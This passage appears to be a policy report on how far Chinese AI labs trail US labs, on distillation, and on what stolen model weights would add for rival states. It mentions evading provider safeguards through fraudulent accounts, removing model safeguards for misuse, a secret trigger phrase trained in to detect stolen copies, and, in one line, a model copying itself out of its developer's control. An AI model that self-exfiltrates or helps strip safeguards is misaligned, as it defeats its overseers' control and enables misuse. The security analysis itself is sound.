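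Differences between skills are just as large. K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard for building web pages, scoring 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. According to scaling01, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in mathematics. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested cyber skills or long documents.

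Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of benchmarks is a poor measure of the gap between leaders and followers over several years. Once leaders are near the maximum score on an old benchmark, a follower can catch up on it without matching their newer abilities.

The lag in the table is the time since the frontier had the follower's present ability. Analysts also estimate a forward-looking lag, which is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. scaling01 estimated a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, and expected Chinese models to match it after 11 months on the national trend, or about 8.6 months on Moonshot's own trend. The forward-looking lag is more useful for judging how long an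 advantage will last, but it depends on guesses about future progress.

Counting unreleased models can triple the estimated gap between leader and follower. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum discussion from before K3, starts by observing that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 two months after Opus came out. One reply objects that Anthropic was already using Mythos internally in February, which would make the gap about six months. In scaling01's opinion, K3 seemed to have caught up mostly because American companies were holding back their strongest models.

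The scores are uncertain. In July, scaling01 put K3 at 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, and Fable 5 at 160. Both scores are lower than SCSP's, but the gap between the models is almost the same. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.4 Pro spans about five points, more than the 3.5 points that a follower three months behind needs to catch up. So a follower could take a narrow lead without anyone being sure of it.

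Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote after K3's release that China had caught up in frontier AI, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His claim fits the coding rankings but not the results in mathematics or cyber skills. Earlier in the year, two heads of Chinese AI projects were more pessimistic. The White Box's *US China War Guide for 2026* quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, as saying the gap might be widening. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese developers a 20% chance or less of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

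### How a follower could take the lead

One way for a follower to overtake the leader is to catch up cheaply and spend the savings on original research. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 10 and would have to spend 8 to match the leader's public model by itself. If distillation cuts that cost to 2, the laboratory has 8 left for new ideas instead of 2. Epoch AI considers such innovation the only way for a laboratory short of computing power to pass the frontier, while copying and distillation mainly help it catch up. But once a laboratory has caught up, a small original advance is enough to pass the leader.

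This route is difficult because the leader is doing research too. In the example, a follower that quadruples its research budget still has much less than a leader that spends 100. Some inventions also help the leader more. Epoch AI notes that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings larger savings to developers that use more computing power. A follower would need ideas that work well at its own scale and that the leader doesn't quickly adopt.

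AI that speeds up AI research offers another route. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (2026) that a distilled coding agent can help its new owner generate training data, write training software and automate evaluations. Each of these makes the next model easier to build, so the benefit of distillation could compound. K3 already has one skill of this kind. In July it was level with Fable 5 at the frontier of KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write efficient low-level code for AI chips. Researchers need such code to try out new designs without wasting computing power.

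But the leader has better agents and more chips to run them on. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap if AI's contribution to research grows, even if the difference in computing power stays the same. Suppose AI makes everyone's research 50% faster, so the leader gains 21 points a year instead of 14. A follower that still needs three months to copy a model now has to beat its teacher by 5.25 points instead of 3.5. If agents also shorten the copying to two months, the required margin falls back to 3.5 points. AI improves the follower's relative position only if it helps the follower more than the leader, but distillation gives the follower an older version of what the leader already uses.

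Wildeford and Bearman give a stronger reason to think a follower might stay in the race than to think it would win. A country that is four months behind when rapid AI-driven research begins is better off than one that is a year behind.

The leader could also slow down, voluntarily or because of regulation. This would help a follower only if it can make progress without new models to learn from.

### Does dependence dull original work?

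Some critics think distillation weakens this ability. A laboratory that can buy good examples has less reason to learn how to produce them, and its researchers may spend their time reproducing the leader's work. If so, distillation saves the laboratory time now but makes it less likely to take the lead later.

Stenlund reported in October that, according to Chinese media, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming had warned that distillation can bring companies close to the frontier but not necessarily past it. The original report seems to be an article that The Information published in August, but a Chinese summary of it, *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026), doesn't include this warning. According to the summary, two employees told The Information about a July meeting of Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, where Zhang said the company wouldn't use distillation as a shortcut, even if it fell behind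 Chinese competitors. He wanted to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, which he didn't specify. The warning may therefore be an interpretation of what he said. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) also reports that he refused to rely on distillation.

ByteDance is the closest thing to a test of how a large Chinese laboratory fares without distilling its rivals' models. It reportedly banned the practice in 2023 and accepted that its progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Employees named the ban as one reason its language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories, and they argue about it again whenever a competitor releases a strong open-weight model.

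So far, abstaining hasn't put ByteDance ahead. On 4 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, who runs the later stages of its language-model training, admitted the company wasn't among the front-runners, according to TMTPost's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026). He attributed this to the leading laboratories' head start, engineering experience and greater resources, and thought they might be pretraining on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use. So the ban may explain only a small part of ByteDance's position. Three years may also be too short for long-term research to pay off.

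In the second part of their *O1 Replication Journey*, published in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned more directly against relying too much on distillation. They had fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of reasoning chains distilled from OpenAI's o1, and it beat o1-preview on AIME. It worried them that this took little technical effort, and they concluded that the field needed researchers who could reason from first principles more than it needed another strong model.

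Their concern has become more relevant as reinforcement learning has grown. According to Stenlund, American companies now use more than half of their computing power for it and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024. These methods can produce abilities that no existing model has, so a laboratory that only learned to distil would lack practice in the work that advances the frontier.

Yet the laboratories accused of heavy distillation still do original work. DeepSeek invented the reinforcement learning method behind R1 and a design that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. mtslive notes that American laboratories have adopted several techniques from Chinese ones. Moonshot's main change from K3 to K3.1 Pro was more reinforcement learning, according to its announcement. Laboratories can evidently distil and innovate at the same time. They might have innovated more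 without distillation, but ByteDance's record gives little sign of that. The warnings are based on judgement about how researchers behave, not measurements.

### What if the leader slowed down?

On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that anyone who wants American companies to slow down and spend more time on safety should ask how large the gap would be if the companies did so, rather than the usual question of how large it is now. The current gap isn't enough to work this out, because two followers at the same distance may have got there in different ways.

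A second formula makes this clearer. Let a be the number of points a follower would gain each year through its own work. Distillation adds more when the follower is far behind, because it has more to learn, so let its contribution be k times the gap. Then

yearly change in the gap = g − a − k · gap

The gap settles at (g − a)/k. More distillation raises k and shrinks the gap, but can't close it completely while the follower's own progress is slower than the leader's. A follower whose own progress is faster will eventually lead, with or without distillation.

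Two hypothetical laboratories are both 4 points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year. The independent one gains 10 points a year from its own work and 4 from distillation (k = 1). The dependent one gains 4 from its own work and 10 from distillation (k = 2.5).

| Situation | Independent laboratory | Dependent laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Leader continues at 14 points a year | stays 4 points behind | stays 4 points behind |
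| Leader slows to 7 points a year | takes the lead after 10 months | settles 1.2 points behind |
| Leader stops completely | takes the lead after 4 months | takes the lead after 6 months |
| Leader continues, but distillation ends | falls behind by another 4 points a year | falls behind by another 10 points a year |

Only the independent laboratory would overtake a leader that slowed moderately, but both would overtake one that stopped, since even a laboratory that makes little progress alone will pass a leader that makes none. After a one-year stop, the independent laboratory would be about 6.6 points ahead and the dependent one about 2. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out unreleased models and the chance that dependence reduces a follower's own progress. But they show why we can't infer from a four-month lag alone whether a follower would overtake a leader that slowed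 down.

mtslive points out a tension in the American debate. Some of the same people argue that a slowdown would let China overtake and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. The table shows when both can be true. A dependent follower would slow down with the leader if the leader merely reduced its pace, but it could still overtake during a long pause.

American companies could also slow their public releases while continuing their research, which raises u in the first formula. If they kept each model to themselves for three extra months, a follower with c = 3 would be 7 points behind the true frontier instead of 3.5. The companies would keep their lead over followers that rely on distillation, but they would lose sales. Delaying releases would also do little to slow AI progress itself, which is what advocates of a slowdown want.

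It is unknown whether Moonshot and DeepSeek are more like the independent laboratory or the dependent one. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Stenlund cites an estimate that the lag, now three to six months, would nearly double. Such an estimate needs a time frame, because a follower that can no longer distil keeps falling further behind if its own progress is slower than the leader's. In the example, the gap would double in a year for the independent laboratory and in less than five months for the dependent one.

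Better evidence may soon be available. According to Stenlund, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the collection of its models' outputs by 90% to 99%, but wasn't sure the effect would last. If other providers achieve the same and Chinese laboratories still keep pace through 2027 without extra computing power, those laboratories are probably closer to the independent case, and an American slowdown would carry a greater risk of losing the lead. If they quickly fall behind, Wildeford and Bearman will have been right to compare current fears with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers overestimated the Soviet arsenal and so planned their defences badly.

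## How much would stolen weights add for a rival state?

A rival state that can already stay within a few months of the leader has less reason to steal the leader's weights. The weights' value to that state depends on how much more it could do with them than with its own models, distilled data and open-weight models.

Nobody has measured how much stolen weights would add for a rival state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Some leading models have leaked, but a leak gives everyone the weights, so it doesn't show what one state would gain from having them alone.

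### Two opposite conclusions

Some people argue that weights are still the most valuable thing for a rival to steal, because distillation leaves the student weaker than its teacher. Others argue that theft would add little, because distillation and open-weight models already provide most of what a rival wants.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are valuable because they are the product of everything a developer spends on chips, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model takes all the same inputs, but someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that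 price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

But RAND was comparing theft with training a model from scratch, and rivals now have cheaper options. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails the best public models by about three months on one measure. RAND noted that once a developer publishes a model, securing particular copies of it has no value. A free model that is almost as good also reduces the value of a secret one, but by less.

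In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that frontier weights aren't that valuable "on the margin" if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* adds that for many applications the practical advantages of open models can outweigh small gains in performance. A state that downloads an open-weight model can already modify it, remove its safeguards and use it without fear that a foreign company will cut off access.

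Neither conclusion follows from the evidence on distillation alone. Even if distillation never puts a follower ahead, the follower may be so close that stealing the leader's weights would help it little. On the other hand, a model with 90% of the leader's score may be much less than 90% as useful, because small differences in reliability add up over long tasks.

The value of theft is also uncertain, because it depends on how much distillation fails to transfer. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who consider distillation a serious threat, acknowledge that the amount it transfers is disputed.

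### Why a state might steal weights

Banerjee lists several possible motives for stealing weights. The table compares them with what a rival can do without stealing anything.

| Motive | Banerjee's assessment | Alternative without theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sell public access to the model | Unprofitable, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs | Sell access to an open-weight model |
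| Learn how the developer builds models | Weights reveal the architecture but little else, unless the model was trained on company secrets | Study published research and open-weight models |
| Remove safeguards and misuse the model | Possible with further training | Do the same with a somewhat weaker open-weight model |
| Sell the weights to another state | Might bring in over $100 million, but the resale value is doubtful | None, but buyers can download similar models free |
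| Use a model before its release | Valuable if the model greatly speeds up AI research | None |
| Publish the weights for ideological reasons | Unlikely for a state, because of the diplomatic cost | Publish a model of its own |

Banerjee also considers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, but this isn't a motive for a state. Early access is the most important motive in the table for which a rival has no good substitute.

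### A sum in months

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much time theft could save:

gain = L + U − T

where

- L is the number of months by which the rival's best available model lags behind the public frontier;
- U is the number of months by which the stolen model is ahead of the public frontier;
- T is the number of months the thief needs to put the stolen model to use.

If the rival keeps pace with the frontier, it will match the stolen model by itself L + U months after the theft. It can't use the stolen model for the first T of those months. For the remaining L + U − T months, it has a better model than it would have had otherwise.

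| Illustrative case | L | U | T | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, rival close behind | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 months |
| Public model, thief slow to get it running | 3 | 0 | 4 | none |
| Public model, rival further behind after losing access to American models | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 months |
| Unreleased model, rival close behind | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 months |
| Unreleased model, rival further behind | 6 | 6 | 1 | 11 months |

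If the thief is three months behind a public model and needs four months to get the stolen copy running, its own next model will be as good before the stolen one works. Such delays are possible because the thief needs software that runs the model efficiently on its own chips. American laboratories increasingly use chips designed by Google and Amazon, and a model built for those may need a lot of work to run on others.

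Defences against distillation also make theft more attractive. If they increase a rival's lag from three months to six, stealing a public model gains the rival five months instead of two. A provider that makes its outputs harder to collect therefore has more reason to protect its weights.

The gain also depends on the skill. The assessment cited by CFR put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber skills, so a thief who stole a public model and needed a month to set it up would gain about five months in that area. Those months could be very valuable to an attacker if defenders needed them to fix their software.

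### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. The company was making a case for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress the danger. In a more cautious review of the public evidence in June, Epoch AI put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear.

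Companies without access had little to distil. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group of users gained access to the model on the day it launched. But a small group could hardly have collected outputs on the scale of the earlier campaigns, for which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Stealing Mythos Preview would have saved a Chinese laboratory much more time than stealing a public model. Chinese models would need 8.6 to 11 months to match it, by scaling01's estimate, so a thief who took one month to set it up would have gained roughly eight to ten months. The wait may have been shorter on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored the later Claude Fable 5.1 in October, but a thief would still have gained about five months.

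In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Distillers could now query it, but Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. On those requests, a distiller would have learned from the weaker model, while a thief with the weights could have removed the safeguards. Stolen weights can therefore remain valuable in sensitive areas such as hacking, even after a model's public release.

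### A teacher with nothing withheld

A thief can also use the stolen model as a teacher. The thief can see the model's hidden reasoning and full token probabilities, so it can use on-policy distillation. It can also query the model as much as its chips allow, without a provider noticing and closing its accounts.

The token probabilities could be especially useful for training agents, since Ma and colleagues found that their advantage over fine-tuning on text was greatest in software engineering. But the teachers in that study were specialised copies of the student. A stolen teacher would normally come from a different company and might divide words into different tokens, which would make it harder to compare the two models' probabilities.

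A stolen teacher also runs on the thief's own chips instead of the provider's. Lambert's upper estimate for the campaigns against Claude is 400 billion tokens. At the rate DeepSeek generated the data for its R1 students, generating that many would take about 465,000 chip-hours, or 19 days on 1,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $930,000, compared with $6 million through an API. But a laboratory with plenty of money and too few chips might prefer to pay the $6 million.

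Even so, a rival state may benefit from using the stolen model to train a smaller one that needs far fewer chips to run, as DeepSeek did with its own R1. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen internal models could also provide training data for China's next generation of models.

### A state with strong laboratories and many chips

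China is the main example of a state whose laboratories could use stolen weights to run the model, train it further and distil it into their own. But they are so close to the frontier that stealing a public model would save them little time. They would gain much more from an unreleased model.

Inference compute is the main limit on how much stolen weights would add. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies already use their chips to train models and serve customers, so running a stolen model would take chips away from that work.

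Suppose the stolen model is as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it fills 5.6 terabytes, so a single copy needs at least 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If one copy can serve 100 agents at once, a research programme with 10,000 agents needs 7,000 chips. A large Chinese laboratory could probably find that many for an important project, but serving millions of customers would take far more.

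Selling access would also reveal the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to check whether a rival's service is running a stolen copy. Stolen weights are therefore better suited to secret military, intelligence or research work than to commercial competition.

### A state with computers but no leading laboratory

The Washington think tank CSIS found in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has some computing capacity but isn't trying to compete at the frontier, and that Russian developers instead build military and government applications on open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

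Russian companies do the same. T-Bank builds its language models on Qwen and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Qwen and DeepSeek together processed 34.7% of all tokens on Yandex's cloud platform in the first half of 2026, while Yandex's own models processed 54%. Use of Chinese models on the platform had grown more than fivefold in a year, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

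Wildeford and Bearman argue that when distillation improves Chinese open-weight models, it also strengthens the Russian military. Russia thus benefits from distillation without querying an American model itself. Wildeford and Bearman cite CSIS research on how these models are used to process intelligence, analyse reconnaissance and model battlefield situations in Ukraine. Military developers run the models on closed networks.

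Because Russia can download the best Chinese models, it is formally only a few months further from the frontier than the leader. But it may not be able to run them on a large scale. According to CSIS, Russia plans to raise its national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop (a billion billion operations per second) by 2030. At 380 trillion operations per second for each H100, that is an increase from about 190 chips to about 2,600. The 190 chips could hold two copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, and 2,600 is only about two and a half times the number the Allen Institute used to train Olmo 3. Russia may be counting more precise, slower arithmetic, which would make the real chip numbers several times higher.

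The quality of available models is only one of the things holding Russia back. Poor software, slow institutions and a lack of certified systems would limit a stolen language model too. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military rates its image and signal processing at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, but its language processing at only 1 to 3, which means it is still experimental. A frontier model is also far too large for the small computers on board drones, where Russia has made much of its progress.

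Stealing the weights could help Russia much more with hacking. A few copies of a very capable model could support a team of skilled hackers, even if Russia couldn't offer the model to its whole army. If the developer had kept the model's hacking skills from the public, open-weight models wouldn't be an adequate substitute.

### A state with neither

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a dilemma for every state without a frontier developer. If such a state comes to need frontier AI to defend hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, relying on foreign-controlled models becomes a security risk. In June 2026, the American government showed that it might restrict access by issuing an export control directive to a frontier AI company.

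Stolen weights would protect a state from losing access, but open-weight models already do this. *China's AI Heist* points out that capable open-weight models now run on laptops and phones. For a state without data centres, using one of these is much more practical than stealing a model it can't run. In the formula, T has no limit until the state gets the necessary chips. It could rent them abroad, but putting the stolen weights on another company's machines would make the theft easier to discover.

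A state that is good at stealing models may still be unable to make much use of them. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations, but the country presumably has far too few advanced chips to run a frontier model widely. Such a state might sell or trade the weights. A buyer that already had good open-weight models would have little reason to pay much for a public model, but might pay a great deal for an unreleased one.

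### Catching up or overtaking?

Stolen weights would give a rival state one model but few of the methods that produced it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) distinguishes weights from algorithmic insights, the techniques and practical knowledge behind better models. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but can apply a stolen insight to every model it trains afterwards.

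Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. If a rival had stolen this method before its developers published it, the rival wouldn't have had a finished model, but it could have made all its later models more useful. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving per year.

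Using such methods requires chips, data and skilled researchers. China might therefore gain more in the long run from stolen methods than from stolen weights. Russia would probably gain more from weights, because it lacks the resources to train a frontier model even if it knew how.

A strong laboratory can train the stolen model further. A leader improving by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would gain 3.8 points in 99 days, the time between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. A thief that started with the best public model and improved it by more than 3.8 points in that time could take the public lead. To reach the true frontier, it would also have to beat the leader's unreleased models, which the leader could improve with similar training.

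Banerjee argues that theft could also help a lagging rival overtake the leader by speeding up its research. In his example, OpenAI has an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A rival that stole the model would have the same tool, which would make it much easier to overtake OpenAI. The Cipher Brief makes the more modest claim that stolen models could help China reach long-term technological parity.

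Whether such a theft lets the rival overtake the leader depends on how the leader uses the model. In the earlier example, an independent laboratory is 4 points behind and gains 10 points a year from its own work, while the leader gains 14. The table leaves out distillation and shows what happens if an AI model speeds up their research.

| Situation | Leader's gain per year | Rival's gain per year | Change in the gap |
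|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader has a model that makes research five times faster | 70 points | 10 points | grows by 60 points |
| The rival steals it and gets the same speed-up | 70 points | 50 points | grows by 20 points |
| The rival steals it, but the leader limits its own use and gets only a threefold speed-up | 42 points | 50 points | shrinks by 8 points |

If the leader and the rival get the same speed-up, theft keeps the rival from falling 60 points behind in a year but doesn't put it in the lead. If the leader limits its use of the model for safety reasons and the rival doesn't, the rival catches up in six months and then moves ahead. In practice, a rival with fewer chips would run fewer copies and get a smaller speed-up. It would also have to set up the model quickly, because a leader improving at 70 points a year gains almost 6 points a month.

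Theft therefore gives a rival state a chance to overtake the leader that ordinary distillation can't, but only if the rival has enough computing power and uses the model more effectively, or with less restraint, than the leader does.

### Which attackers to defend against

RAND defines five security levels for model weights according to the attackers a system can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers |
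|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The world's most capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the release of Mythos Preview, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which means they probably couldn't withstand a determined attack by a leading state. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker similarly estimated that most companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

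A company could decide which models need the strongest protection by estimating how much a rival would gain from stealing each one. If stealing a public model would put a state only two months ahead, the state has less reason to make that theft a top priority. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be a much more tempting target. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a similar policy, but based on risk. It proposes stronger default security for internal models that pose more risk than the company's leading public model, with protection against leading state attackers as a minimum. Internal versions may lack safeguards or have access to the systems that train other models, so they can be dangerous even when they aren't more capable.

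The experts in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also consider state attackers a major concern. Of all the priorities they scored, they rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important. The ranking doesn't show how much theft would add to distillation, because the experts weren't comparing the two. Some of the report's authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

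Companies may need more security than today's small gaps suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the highest levels of protection to start planning secure buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now, because these can take years. Stealing a public model in December 2026 might gain China only a month or two, but a company that waits until it has a model that can greatly speed up research may not have time to build the defences it needs.
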